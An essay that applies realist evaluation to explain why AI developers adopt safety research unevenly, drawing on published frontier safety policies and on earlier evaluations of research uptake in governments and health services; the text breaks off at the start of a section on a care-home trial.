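# Realist evaluation and the uneven uptake of AI safety research

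## The question realist evaluation asks, and its terms

In realist evaluation, the evaluator asks what works for whom, in what circumstances and why, and answers by testing theories of how a programme causes change. The British social scientists Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley set out the approach in *Realistic Evaluation* (1997), and evaluators have since applied it to policing, health care, education and foreign aid. In this literature, a "programme" is almost any deliberate attempt to change what people do, from a prison literacy class to security cameras in a car park.

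The method is suited to explaining why companies respond differently to the same AI safety research. Suppose two frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the leading edge of capability, "developers" for short) read the same safety result, and nobody at either company doubts it. One uses the result in how it trains or releases models, and the other does not. Because the result is the same, its quality cannot explain the difference in research uptake, meaning the use each organisation makes of the result in its decisions or practice. The explanation has to come from the people who read the result and the conditions they work under.

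Evaluators of social programmes met the same difficulty long before AI. *Realist evaluation*, a briefing from TASO, a British centre for evidence on access to higher education, describes Pawson and Tilley's objection to the standard experiment. They argue that an experimenter who reduces a programme to a few variables and compares the people who receive it with a control group strips out the context and learns only the average effect. An official who then extends the programme to new towns cannot tell whether it will work there or, if it fails, why.

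*Realist Evaluation* (Pawson and Tilley, 2004), funded by the British Cabinet Office, replaces the question "Does this program work?" with "What works for whom in what circumstances and in what respects, and how?" To answer this, an evaluator has to find the conditions that separate the people a programme helps from those it does not, use more than one measure of success, and explain what produced the change. Any national programme will have winners and losers, both between sites and within them, and Pawson and Tilley aim to explain that variation.

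### Four claims about programmes

The longer question assumes that programmes are theories. Somebody has an opinion about what causes a problem and a guess about what would change it, and the programme puts the guess into practice. For example, some health educators blamed teenagers' unhealthy habits on the film, soap and rock stars they admired, and tried to get sports stars into the teen magazines instead. People in the field called this "Dishy David Beckham theory". Girls enjoyed the pictures but did not exercise more. On this view, the evaluator tests the programme theory, which is an account of how something should bring about change, and revises it as evidence comes in.

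Programmes are also embedded in existing social systems. A job-training course can teach its students well and still leave them unemployed if no local employer is hiring. Pawson and Tilley sort these surroundings into four layers: the capacities of individuals, the relationships between them, the institution, and the wider infrastructure of welfare and public services.

Most programmes are active, meaning they work only through the choices of the people they reach. Fluoride in the water supply is a rare exception, since it protects the teeth of anyone who drinks the water. A campaign to brush twice a day works only if people follow the advice, and they may instead forget it, find it dull, dispute the science or resent the paternalism. Similarly, a published safety result changes nothing at a company until somebody there decides to act on it.

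Finally, programmes are open systems. Staff leave, politics shifts, other schemes interfere, and the people a programme targets learn. Young troublemakers, for example, at first feared town-centre cameras, but then worked out where the cameras pointed and how long the police took to arrive. Researchers watched some of them stage mock fights in front of the cameras for the fun of wasting police time. A programme can undermine the conditions that made it succeed, so a finding about it may not stay true.

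### Mechanism, context, outcome pattern, configuration

A *mechanism* is what a programme offers people together with how they reason about it and respond. It produces the programme's effect and is usually hidden, like the works of a clock. Pawson and Tilley give the example of breakfast clubs, which primary schools run to improve children's results and which have at least nine possible mechanisms. A club may give hungry children a nutritious start that helps them concentrate, or bring children in when they would otherwise loiter or abscond. It may let them gossip and work off high spirits before lessons, show a less formal side of school to those who don't enjoy books, let teachers spot trouble and prepare for the day, or give parents and staff a place to meet and support each other. The other three mechanisms are harmful. Children may mess about because only ancillary staff are on duty,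 they may use the club to plan the day's misbehaviour, and the wrong food may put some families off.

A rise in test scores fits several of these explanations equally well. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to ask what other effects each would have. If the food matters, the children who get no breakfast at home should gain most, and if the early start matters, lateness should fall whatever anyone eats. The answer matters to a second school that wants to copy the club, because a school whose pupils already eat well has little to gain from the food. Pawson and Tilley don't use the word "mechanism" for the parts of a package (such as a breakfast club, IT kiosks and neighbourhood wardens in a regeneration scheme) or for the steps by which staff deliver it. Each part and each step has its own mechanisms.

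*Context* means the existing conditions that determine whether a mechanism operates. Pawson and Tilley list nine for prison education, which might rehabilitate prisoners by improving their thinking, social skills and qualifications. Three concern the prisoner: being free of drugs and alcohol, being tired of prison, and having some wish to stop offending. Two concern the prison, where education staff have to steer between the violent, macho culture of the wings and an institutional culture of containment and surveillance. The other four concern life after release: a stable home, further education and training, employers who will take on former prisoners, and neighbours and workmates who tend towards tolerance rather than retribution.

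The same class, with the same teacher, can therefore succeed with one prisoner and fail with another. For this reason, Pawson and Tilley warn against confusing context with locality, and they regard age, sex, ethnicity and social class as rough indicators at best. For example, a company's being in London is a location, while its safety team's power to delay a release is a context if that power affects whether anyone uses the result.

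The *outcome pattern* is the spread of intended and unintended results across different contexts, and evaluators can rarely see it from a single measure. When a council hands out free smoke alarms, Pawson and Tilley suggest counting how many alarms households installed properly and how many they kept in order over the years. Those figures may give a better idea of how, why and for whom the alarms help than a count of deaths by fire. Unexpected changes can also help explain how a programme works. If theft falls after a car park installs cameras, but more drivers also use it, then passers-by may be putting thieves off. The evaluator can check by comparing crime in busy and quiet hours.

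A *configuration* links a context, a mechanism and an outcome. The UK government's *Supplementary Guide* to realist evaluation includes the example of Gloria Laycock's trial of property marking in South Wales. Police officers visited every house in three fairly isolated villages and invited the occupants to mark their belongings, amid heavy local publicity. Burglary fell by a statistically significant amount. Marking might have made stolen goods harder to sell, helped the police to convict burglars, helped return goods to their owners, or deterred burglars who foresaw these problems. The evidence tended to support deterrence, and Laycock suggested that the window stickers announcing a household's membership might have deterred burglars, rather than the marks themselves. The configuration is that in small, well-defined communities, where most households take part and everyone hears about the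 scheme, burglars expect a greater risk of arrest, and burglary falls. Pawson and Tilley add that the effect lasts only for a limited time. On this account, a city that bought the marking kits without the publicity would leave out what deters burglars.

A configuration is most useful if it also holds elsewhere. Pawson and Tilley accept that a scheme may fail because one person was obstinate, but knowing that doesn't help anyone running a scheme in another place. A claim such as "street lighting reduces crime" is too general, because it ignores the conditions on which the effect depends. Pawson and Tilley aim for middle-range theory, which is general enough to apply to other cases and specific enough to test. For example, an evaluator who treats a free two-week supply of nicotine patches for poorer smokers as an incentive already knows, from research on other incentives, to ask what the offer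 is worth and how easily people can get the benefit. Poor smokers often buy untaxed tobacco, so they save less by quitting than shop prices suggest.

### Generative causation

This vocabulary rests on a view of causation. *Realist review* (Pawson, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2005) contrasts two models. In the successionist model, researchers establish a cause by introducing it and observing that the effect follows. In a clinical trial, for example, they treat one group, leave a similar group untreated, and attribute the difference between the group averages to the treatment. In the generative model, researchers have explained an effect only when they understand the mechanism that connects it to the cause and the context in which the connection holds. If a training course aims to reduce unemployment, researchers can estimate its effect by comparing average employment among trainees and non-trainees.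 A realist also wants to know whether the course changed anyone's skills and motivation, and whether local employers had vacancies.

Research on arrest for domestic violence shows why the difference matters, and how easily an evaluator can misread mixed results. *The Effects of Arrest on Intimate Partner Violence* (Maxwell, Garner and Fagan, 2001) recounts a trial in Minneapolis in which arresting the suspect halved repeat offences against the same victim over six months. Research teams and police departments then ran five more trials in other American cities. According to one review of all six, arrested suspects reoffended more in three trials and modestly less in the other three. Tilley offered a realist reading in his *Introduction* to a volume on evaluating crime prevention. Arrest tends to shame people who have jobs and a settled place in a community, and shame may inhibit further violence.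 People with neither are more likely to feel anger, which may provoke it. An average over both groups would hide these two opposite mechanisms.

However, some of the variation between cities came from how researchers had measured outcomes. When Maxwell and colleagues pooled the five later trials and standardised the measures, they found a modest benefit from arrest that did not differ significantly between cities. From victims' accounts, they estimated that 36 per cent of arrested suspects reoffended, against 48 per cent of the others; police records showed a smaller reduction that was not statistically significant. Yet the difference by employment seems to have held up. Sherman and Harris (2014), in *Increased death rates of domestic violence victims from arresting vs. warning suspects*, report that arrest consistently reduced reoffending among employed suspects, while among the unemployed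 it either doubled reoffending or had no effect, and that a later pooled analysis of all six trials confirmed the difference. If they are right, the suspect's employment explains the variation better than the city does. Their follow-up in Milwaukee also found that, after 23 years, victims were 64 per cent more likely to have died, mostly of illness, if police had arrested their partner rather than only giving a warning, an outcome that six-month counts of offences could not detect.

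None of this proves that shame and anger caused the split. An employed man also has a wage to lose, and fear of losing it would produce much the same split. Realists call this a rival explanation, a different account that would explain the same pattern of outcomes, and they expect to spend much of their time ruling such explanations out. They still compare groups to do this, but, as TASO explains, they define the groups by the contexts and mechanisms in their theory rather than by who received the programme. Trial researchers can also look for differences between subgroups, and some of them dispute how sharp the contrast between the two models is.

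### Resources, reasoning and degree

People who tried to apply these terms often could not tell a mechanism from a context. Dalkin, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2015), in *What's in a mechanism?*, had this problem when evaluating a scheme to coordinate care for people in the last year of life at 14 general practices in one part of the UK. In all 14, staff put fewer patients with other illnesses than patients with cancer on the palliative care register, and the gap was especially noticeable in care homes. The team could not decide whether the context was the unpredictable course of the other illnesses, care homes in general, or the awkwardness of the register itself.

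They solved it by splitting the mechanism in two. A programme introduces resources into a context, the people there change their reasoning in response, and the change in reasoning leads to the outcome. Where Pawson and Tilley had written "context + mechanism = outcome", Dalkin and colleagues wrote:

M (resources) + C → M (reasoning) = O

The register now fitted into the formula as the resource. The context was the course of the illness, because a patient without cancer may decline badly and then recover. The reasoning was staff's growing anxiety about registering such patients, and the outcome was that few patients were on the register.

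Dalkin and colleagues also objected to saying that mechanisms "fire", which goes back to Pawson and Tilley's comparison with gunpowder. The staff anxiety they observed developed as a patient's illness progressed, and staff with more experience of such patients felt less of it. They prefer to compare mechanisms to a dimmer switch, because they argue that reasoning varies in strength as the context changes, and outcomes vary with it.

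Both halves of the mechanism were already in the 1997 book, as they acknowledge, so the gain is practical. Their evidence for it is their own study and the novices at a summer school who found the formula helpful. That makes the formula a good working tool, but leaves open whether it leads to truer explanations. It does clarify the puzzle about the two developers. A published paper gives both the same resources, such as a technique and the measurements behind it. If one of them acts and the other does not, the evaluator should look for a difference in context, and then for the reasoning that the context encouraged.

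### Where evaluators use the method now

The UK government's *Supplementary Guide*, last updated on 9 July 2025, recommends realist evaluation for pilots, for programmes that officials are about to extend to new places, and for programmes with mixed results. It advises against the method where officials need only the average net effect or have no data on outcomes. Health services researchers also use the method, and a Springer handbook for them includes the chapter *Realist Evaluation of Health Services* (2025). In *Realist Evaluation*, Manzano and Williams (2025) bring together practitioners from five continents who work on climate change, criminology, health and international development.

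One case in the government's guide resembles the puzzle about developers because it concerns companies deciding whether to take up an offer. The British energy department wanted to know why some firms progressed in a transitional scheme for demand-side response, in which electricity users cut or shift their consumption to help balance the grid, and others did not. In one configuration, firms that were new to the energy market but interested in its main auction (context) saw the scheme as a low-risk place to take part and build a customer base (mechanism), which would bring more capacity to the market later (outcome). A randomised trial would not have suited the case because the evaluators had few firms to study and no control over which ones entered. The same problem applies to frontier developers, since there are even fewer of them and evaluators cannot assign them at random to read a paper.

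## Defining what counts as uptake at an AI developer

Before explaining why two developers responded differently to a safety result, an evaluator has to check that realist evaluation suits the question and decide what counts as using the result. Both steps are harder at an AI company than at a school or a hospital, because outsiders see little of what its staff do.

### Whether the method fits

The *Supplementary Guide* recommends realist evaluation for programmes with mixed results, but not where outcome data is missing. It is also a poor choice where people already know how a programme works, or where knowing would change nothing. With many psychiatric drugs, for example, doctors care how the dose relates to the result and can manage without knowing the causal pathway. The *Supplementary Guide* also advises against the method for programmes simple enough to work the same way everywhere,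 and for evaluators without enough money or staff.

Safety research passes most of these tests. Developers differ in how they respond to it, and someone who wants the next result to spread needs to know whether the reason is a lack of evidence, money or a legal duty to act.

The weak point in a realist evaluation of uptake is the outcome data. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades developers on their safety practices twice a year. In the *AI Safety Index* (2026), its staff acknowledge that they cannot verify what companies tell them and that they struggle to distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. Realist evaluation therefore suits some research results better than others. A text watermark leaves a signal in the product and a safety policy is published on a website, so an evaluator has an outcome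 to explain. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their model weights (the files that make up a trained model), so an evaluator needs access to insiders before starting to study that spending.

### What to treat as the intervention

Unlike a programme, a paper has no staff, budget, start date or list of people it should reach. Its authors post it, and anyone may use it or not. Realist evaluation can cope with this, since realists already think of a programme as an opportunity that people take up if they are willing and able. But the evaluator has to choose what the opportunity was, who received it and when. There are at least four candidates for the opportunity: the paper, a shared tool, a joint project and a public commitment.

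All four appear in the history of frontier safety policies, the documents in which developers set out which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for such capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023. If the evaluator treats the idea itself as the intervention, as one would with a paper, every developer that could have read about it belongs in the study, including those that never promised anything. Comparison is then easy because the resource is the same for everyone, but it is hard to show that a given developer got the idea from METR rather than from a competitor or its own staff.

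METR has also written example policies that companies can adapt. A tool like this makes an idea easier to try, and copied wording can reveal who used it. But a developer that wrote its own policy would not count as a user of the tool, even if it had adopted the whole idea.

A joint project gives a developer people to work with as well as a result. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) disclose in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that their organisation, the non-profit SaferAI, helped the Emirati company G42 write its policy. An evaluator who compares G42 with a company that had no such help is comparing different resources as well as different contexts.

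A public commitment is the easiest form of uptake to count because it comes with a date and a list of signatories. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish a safety framework. But they chose to sign, so they may have been keener than other companies to begin with. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their first policies, in September and December 2023, so the summit cannot have caused either. Of the 12 signatories that METR counted as having published by the end of 2025, at most ten could have been responding to the commitment.

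### The uptake scale

Uptake is a matter of degree, and a yes-or-no measure would group a developer that tried a technique once with one that applies it to every model. The five-step scale below is a working tool, not an established measure.

| Step | What has to be true | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Known | People at the developer who could act on the result are aware of it | Staff cite it, co-write it or sign a statement about it |
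| Tested | Staff have tried it on the developer's own models or procedures | A paper, blog post or system card (the document a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards) that reports the trial |
| Adopted on paper | The developer has promised the practice or written it into a policy | The text, with its date and version, and whether it contains "will" or "may" |
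| In use | Staff apply it to models that the developer trains or releases | Results for a named model, an outside auditor's account, or a feature that outsiders can check |
| Still in use a year later | The practice has outlasted new models, new staff and revised policies | The same kind of evidence at least twelve months on, and a history of changes |

Developers can take the steps out of order. Engineers may use a technique for years before anyone writes it into a policy, and a company may publish a policy that its engineers barely follow. Evaluators have also found this gap between policy and practice in government ministries. Recording the evidence for each step separately is therefore better than giving each developer one score.

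xAI, which makes the Grok models, shows the gap between paper and use. Stelling and colleagues report that it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (a short form of system card), although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Its draft policy had also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations, and the final policy, which xAI published in August, no longer contained them.

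A developer's own account is weak evidence that a practice is in use. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed companies in 2026, Google DeepMind chose the highest option, "fully implemented", for its framework, but explained that this meant it had implemented everything required by the policy and by the risks it had detected. By that definition, a company that detects few risks can claim full implementation while doing little. The institute's table listed Google DeepMind's implementation as "in progress".

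For the fifth and last step, the evaluator has to follow a particular practice rather than a document. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4 in 2026, so the policy has lasted more than a year. But in version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally, and it published its reasons at length. The pause commitment therefore does not reach the fifth step, although the policy does.

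### Four kinds of non-uptake

When a developer shows no sign of using a result, it may have ignored the result, examined and rejected it, replaced it with something else, or used it without disclosing that. Each possibility needs a different explanation, and an evaluator who treats them as one will look for a single mechanism where there are several.

Rejection is the easiest to identify, because some companies give reasons. The Canadian developer Cohere excludes the risks of AI systems acting autonomously or copying themselves from its policy because, it says, the research behind those risks lacks mature methods and clear threat models. Cohere's staff evidently considered the research, so the evaluator should ask what evidence would have persuaded them rather than why they never saw it.

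Replacement is harder to judge because someone has to decide whether the substitute serves the same purpose. IBM and Samsung both signed the Seoul commitments. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM has summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung has published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counts neither as a policy for managing severe risks. An evaluator looking for any written safety procedure might count both.

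Developers may use safety research without disclosing it, because they do a good deal of safety work that they never publish. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. In July, Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished. Some reasons for not publishing are ordinary. Writing a paper takes time, many results are small, and a description of how to defeat a safeguard helps attackers. But a company might also keep a technique private to stay ahead of competitors or avoid bad publicity, and outsiders cannot tell how often that happens.

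Some developers may have safety frameworks that they have not published. Mistral, a French developer, signed the Seoul commitments but has not published a framework. It has also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office, so it may have a policy that officials can read but the public cannot. Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI, told the Future of Life Institute that it has an internal plan for keeping highly capable AI under control but has not published it because the field is changing too fast.

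Ignoring a result leaves no trace, so an evaluator can establish that a developer ignored one only by ruling out the alternatives, usually by interviewing staff. Until then, the accurate entry is "no public evidence" rather than "not used".

### Frontier safety policies as an outcome pattern

With these definitions, an evaluator can count cases of uptake. Suppose the intervention is the Seoul commitment and the outcome is that a signatory adopts a safety policy on paper. The commitment's text, held in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), names 16 signatories, and four more companies joined later. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed 12 of the 20, or 60 per cent, as having published a policy. METR's (2025) list from March of that year had the same 12 companies.

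The latest full count, in the March 2026 revision of the paper by Stelling and colleagues, is still 12. Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two signatories are IBM and Samsung. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which covers only nine companies, still listed Mistral and Z.ai as signatories without a published framework.

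Nine of the 11 American signatories had published a policy, and none of the three Chinese ones had. Country does not explain every difference, because the two companies from the United Arab Emirates also differed. G42 published a policy and the Technology Innovation Institute did not. SaferAI's help to G42 is one possible explanation, but G42 may have decided to publish before SaferAI helped.

The pattern changes with the outcome the evaluator chooses. All 12 policies describe safeguards for releasing a model, but METR found conditions for halting development in only eight. If uptake means a written promise to halt development in some circumstances, it falls from 60 to 40 per cent. Four of those eight companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have since weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute.

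The 12 policies also vary in quality. Stelling and colleagues scored them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The criteria are deliberately demanding, so the differences between companies are more informative than the low totals. A company that adopted the best existing provision for each criterion would score 54 per cent, which suggests that many companies could promise more than they do.

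Evidence that companies carry out their policies is thinner and less stable. In a table from late 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed xAI's framework as substantially implemented, based on xAI's own survey answer. In 2026 xAI did not return the survey, and the institute moved it down to "in progress", though xAI's practices may not have changed. The institute also changed Z.ai's entry from a published framework to none. The earlier entry was probably a mistake, because companies do not usually withdraw a published policy and METR had never counted one from Z.ai.

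Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Any policy these companies publish now could be a response to the Seoul commitment, to SB 53 or to both. An evaluator who wants to explain voluntary uptake should therefore stop the count at the end of 2025.

Stelling and colleagues suggest, but do not test, some reasons why Microsoft and Amazon score lower than Anthropic and OpenAI on governing AI risk despite their long experience of corporate governance. Frontier AI may need different practices, the companies may not have carried their experience over into their policies, or developers of less capable models may face less outside pressure to document what they do. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also grade companies without testing why they differ. Assessments like these supply outcomes that a realist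 evaluation could try to explain.

### How much a published policy requires

"Adopted on paper" can mean anything from a loose intention to a firm rule. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these degrees of commitment using affordance theory, which began in psychology as an account of the actions objects make possible. A football makes a game possible, but only for people who have found the ball, can play and have others to play with.

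One study applied the theory to the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. It classified the provisions on the chief executive, an internal Safety Advisory Group and a board committee by how strongly each steers that person or group. The weakest provisions only allow an action, stronger ones encourage or request it, and the strongest demand it, meaning that nobody can work around them.

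Coggins and colleagues found requests but no demands in OpenAI's policy. The chief executive or a delegate appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, decides how much to spend on carrying out the policy, and may reject the group's recommendations or decide without consulting it. The board may reverse such a decision but does not have to. The policy calls for systematic evaluation of three areas of risk (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI development), which touch only a few of the 24 categories in a widely used catalogue of AI risks. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system, as long as it says so publicly, judges that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and keeps its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

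The absence of demands is partly a result of the method. A company can always rewrite or disregard its own document, so hardly any voluntary policy could contain a demand in this sense. Outside enforcement can change that. Under SB 53, California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The analysis covers only the text, so it shows that the chief executive could overrule the Safety Advisory Group, but not whether this has ever happened. That power was still in place more than a year later, when the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to remove it.

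The uptake scale records who can waive a practice as well as whether the developer's policy mentions it. Two developers may publish similar promises to test models before release. If one lets a single executive skip the tests and the other requires a board vote, they have adopted different practices.

### Whether uneven uptake does harm

Some people who worry about AI risk argue that safety research can make matters worse if only some developers use it. Careful developers spend time and computing power on each new safeguard, while careless ones skip it and move ahead. The lead then grows, because better models attract more investment and help their makers build the next ones. Without regulation, strong safety research could therefore leave a more reckless company in front than less research would. They want more effort to go into regulation, which would slow all developers.

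The argument depends on safeguards being expensive enough to change which developer leads. There is some evidence that caution costs money, since Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing unrestricted use of its model. Yet the three developers with the highest safety grades from the Future of Life Institute in 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also make some of the most capable models. This is evidence against a large penalty for caution, though it does not rule one out, since rich companies can afford both safety teams and bigger models. Some safety work also pays for itself, because even customers who do not worry about catastrophe want AI agents that do not run unauthorised tasks on their computers.

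Early adopters may also make uptake less uneven over time. Stelling and colleagues point out that when one company commits to a measure, others find it harder to call the measure impractical. Safety policies spread in a similar way. A few companies wrote them voluntarily, others promised at Seoul to do the same, and California then required them of large developers.

The more immediate danger may be that uneven uptake weakens the careful developers' own standards. Under several policies, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the company measures risk partly by what other companies have already released, or may relax its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without them. If one developer lowers its standards, the others have grounds to lower theirs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends this flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds could penalise a company whose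 competitors take fewer precautions.

An evaluator can examine both possibilities by widening the outcome pattern beyond who adopted a result. The evaluator would also record how much time and business adopters lost, whether non-adopters gained a competitive advantage, and whether adopters later cited a competitor's behaviour when they weakened a safeguard.

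## What earlier realist evaluations found about why research gets used

An evaluator who wants to know why one developer used a safety result and another did not can start from theories that others have already tested. Realist evaluators have asked much the same question about government ministries, hospitals, care homes and industrial firms. These organizations are not much like AI companies, but in all of them people received something useful from outside and then used it fully, partly or not at all. Four evaluations are especially helpful because the evaluators followed their subjects for two years or more and recorded failures as well as successes.

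### Teaching officials to use research

Many aid officials believe that governments in poorer countries make little use of research because their staff lack the skills to find, judge and apply it. Britain's Department for International Development acted on that belief with Building Capacity to Use Research Evidence (BCURE), a £15.7 million programme that ran from 2013 to 2017. Its six linked projects covered 12 countries in Africa and Asia. Staff trained and mentored officials, helped ministries develop guidelines and tools, and arranged exchanges and policy discussions.

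*Final Evaluation of the Building Capacity to Use Research Evidence (BCURE) Programme* (Vogel and Punton, 2018) reports a three-year realist evaluation of the programme in Bangladesh, Kenya, Pakistan, Sierra Leone, South Africa and Zimbabwe. Over three rounds of evidence collection, the team consulted 567 people, including project staff, trainees, colleagues and managers who had not taken part, senior officials and members of civil society. The team concluded that a lack of skills was only one of many obstacles. Trainees often returned to offices where tight budgets, frequent staff rotation and political pressure gave them little chance to apply what they had learned.

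The evaluators explained the successes with seven mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What happens | What the evaluators found |
|---|---|---|
| Accompaniment | An outside partner supports an institution through a reform, flexibly and with a high level of trust | Projects had most success where they worked this way |
| Self-efficacy | Information, practice or coaching makes people confident that they can do the task | Often not enough to change practice without tools and incentives |
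| Facilitation | A tool or process makes an official's job easier | Help with practical tools and pilots was among the most successful kinds of support |
| Reinforcement | Rewards, reminders, audits or rules give people a reason to work differently | Helped to turn training into routine |
| Showcasing | A good example persuades others of the value of using evidence | Worked for tools that met a real need and had senior support |
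| Adoption | Senior officials decide to make a tool or process standard | Happened in single units and across governments, sometimes perhaps only on paper |
| Critical mass | Enough people change their practice for it to spread to colleagues without further help | Little evidence that it happened |

Not all of these seven are mechanisms in the sense used so far. Self-efficacy and reinforcement describe how people reason and respond, but "adoption" is the decision that a study of uptake is meant to explain. An evaluator who finds it still has to ask what persuaded the senior officials.

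Training changed routines most often where several mechanisms worked together. A course gave officials confidence, a tool saved them time, and a manager or a rule gave them a reason to keep going. The training also had to be practical and aimed at people who could apply it straight away. The *Supplementary Guide* reproduces this configuration, nicknamed the "eye opener".

Many of the projects relied on critical mass, so the weak evidence for it matters. Staff assumed that training enough individuals would spread new habits to everyone else. Even where trainees changed how they worked, the evaluators saw little sign that colleagues or managers followed. They suggest, tentatively, that trainees were scattered across separate units, worked in units with little power, or had managers whom nobody had tried to involve. An AI developer may likewise employ several researchers who know a safety result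 well but have no say in how the company trains its models. Employing them puts the developer on the first step of the uptake scale but is little guide to whether it will reach the next ones.

Vogel and Punton distinguish three levels of success. The most promising changes were in the governments of Bangladesh and Sierra Leone and in the Kenyan parliament, where projects combined new procedures set from the top with training for technical staff. In Kenya, Zimbabwe, Pakistan and South Africa, projects working with a single ministry had pockets of success, such as a good policy pilot or a tool that one unit took up. All six projects also produced scattered changes, in which one person applied a new skill to one policy and nothing further happened.

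Initial interest did not predict these differences well. All six projects appeared to fit government plans, and all had some demand from senior leaders. The evaluators concluded that project staff should have looked beyond this apparent support to the politics and incentives inside each ministry. For the same reason, an evaluator should not treat a company's signature on a safety commitment as a measure of how much its managers want to carry it out.

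Formal adoption could also weaken a practice. Civil service training institutes in Bangladesh and Pakistan added courses on using evidence, which brought the material to far more people. But spreading courses this way tends to weaken the features that had changed people's behaviour, because the courses get shorter, trainees are chosen less carefully and follow-up support is removed. Governments in Bangladesh and Sierra Leone also adopted new procedures for using evidence, and Vogel and Punton saw a real risk that officials would follow them only on paper. Whether officials did more than that depended on money and political support after the programme ended.

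That question was still open when the evaluation finished, because four years is a short time to change how a government works. The evidence also came largely from interviews, many with people who had run or attended the projects and may have wanted them to look useful. This makes the evaluation better at explaining why individuals changed than at showing how much research a ministry went on to use.

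### Researchers and health services as partners

BCURE's project staff came from outside the ministries they hoped to change. In England, the National Institute for Health Research tried to bring the people who produce research and the people who use it into the same partnerships. In 2008 it set up nine Collaborations for Leadership in Applied Health Research and Care (CLAHRCs), each of which joined universities with local health services to do applied research, put findings into practice and train people to do both. It gave them about £100 million over five years, and the National Health Service (NHS) matched that sum.

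Rycroft-Malone, Burton and colleagues (2016), in *Collective action for implementation*, followed three of the nine CLAHRCs from 2009 to 2014, giving them the pseudonyms Oakdown, Ashgrove and Hazeldean. More than 200 people took part in interviews, feedback sessions and meetings that the team observed. The team explored nine initial hypotheses in the first round of fieldwork, rewrote them as configurations, refined these in the next two rounds and tested them in the fourth. The team was left with five configurations after presenting the results in April 2014 to a forum that included members of seven CLAHRCs.

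The first concerns where each partnership started. People at Oakdown had worked together before, and the partnership became productive sooner. At Ashgrove, one clinical academic said it had taken a year to build relationships with local doctors. Founders who thought of research as something to produce and then hand over also wrote that view into their bids, which became the contracts the funder judged them against. An Ashgrove leader estimated that about 80 per cent of the money had gone to research themes and 20 per cent to putting research into practice, and would have changed the split in a new bid. Social scientists call this path dependency, in which an early choice makes later alternatives progressively harder to take.

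How often the two sides met depended on organisational structure. Hazeldean's leaders ran it from the centre and kept research and implementation in separate teams. One of them described the two groups sitting at opposite ends of the same room. Outsiders found it easier to join in where people at several levels shared the lead, as at Oakdown and Ashgrove.

All three partnerships paid "boundary spanners" to work between universities and health services, which was their most visible spending on implementation. The boundary spanners ran teaching sessions, worked with ward staff and carried questions back to researchers. They succeeded when clinicians found them credible. They also helped staff make tools, including a form for assessing patients' risk of blood clots and a guide to improving care for chronic kidney disease. Staff used these tools, and care improved, because the intended users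 had helped to design or adapt them. Rycroft-Malone and colleagues believe that without the boundary spanners the partnerships would have put much less research into practice.

People also asked what they would gain. An Ashgrove academic doubted that the work produced the papers that count in Britain's national assessment of research, while a clinical leader there wanted something that would benefit patients. At Oakdown, the hospital chose projects that helped it meet targets on which part of its income depended, and this did get people involved. Money could also discourage the partnerships from cooperating. When the funder announced a second round of grants, Oakdown's leaders decided to share little of what they had learned, because the other CLAHRCs were now competitors.

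The last configuration is about learning. People reviewed and changed their work where leaders welcomed criticism and collected information they could learn from. One partnership moved staff and money towards implementation after such a review. Other partnerships concentrated on what the funder counted, such as grants and publications, and had little evidence about why a project had worked.

These findings rest on three partnerships, chosen partly for their willingness to help design the study. Directors and programme managers suggested possible interviewees, and people from the CLAHRCs sat on the research team. Insiders can correct an outsider's mistakes, but they may also be slow to blame their own organisations. The study also did not measure how much research each partnership used, so the comparison between Oakdown and the others depends on what people said and the examples they gave.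 The account of competition, for instance, comes from a single leader, though that leader was admitting something unflattering.

### A trial in which extra help made no measurable difference

If credible people inside an organisation help others to use research, giving an organisation such a person should increase uptake. Seers, Rycroft-Malone and colleagues (2018), in *Facilitating Implementation of Research Evidence (FIRE)*, tested this in a randomised trial of 24 care homes for older people in England, Ireland, the Netherlands and Sweden. They asked staff to follow four international recommendations on urinary incontinence: screen residents, assess them in detail, write each one a treatment plan and refer them to a specialist if necessary.

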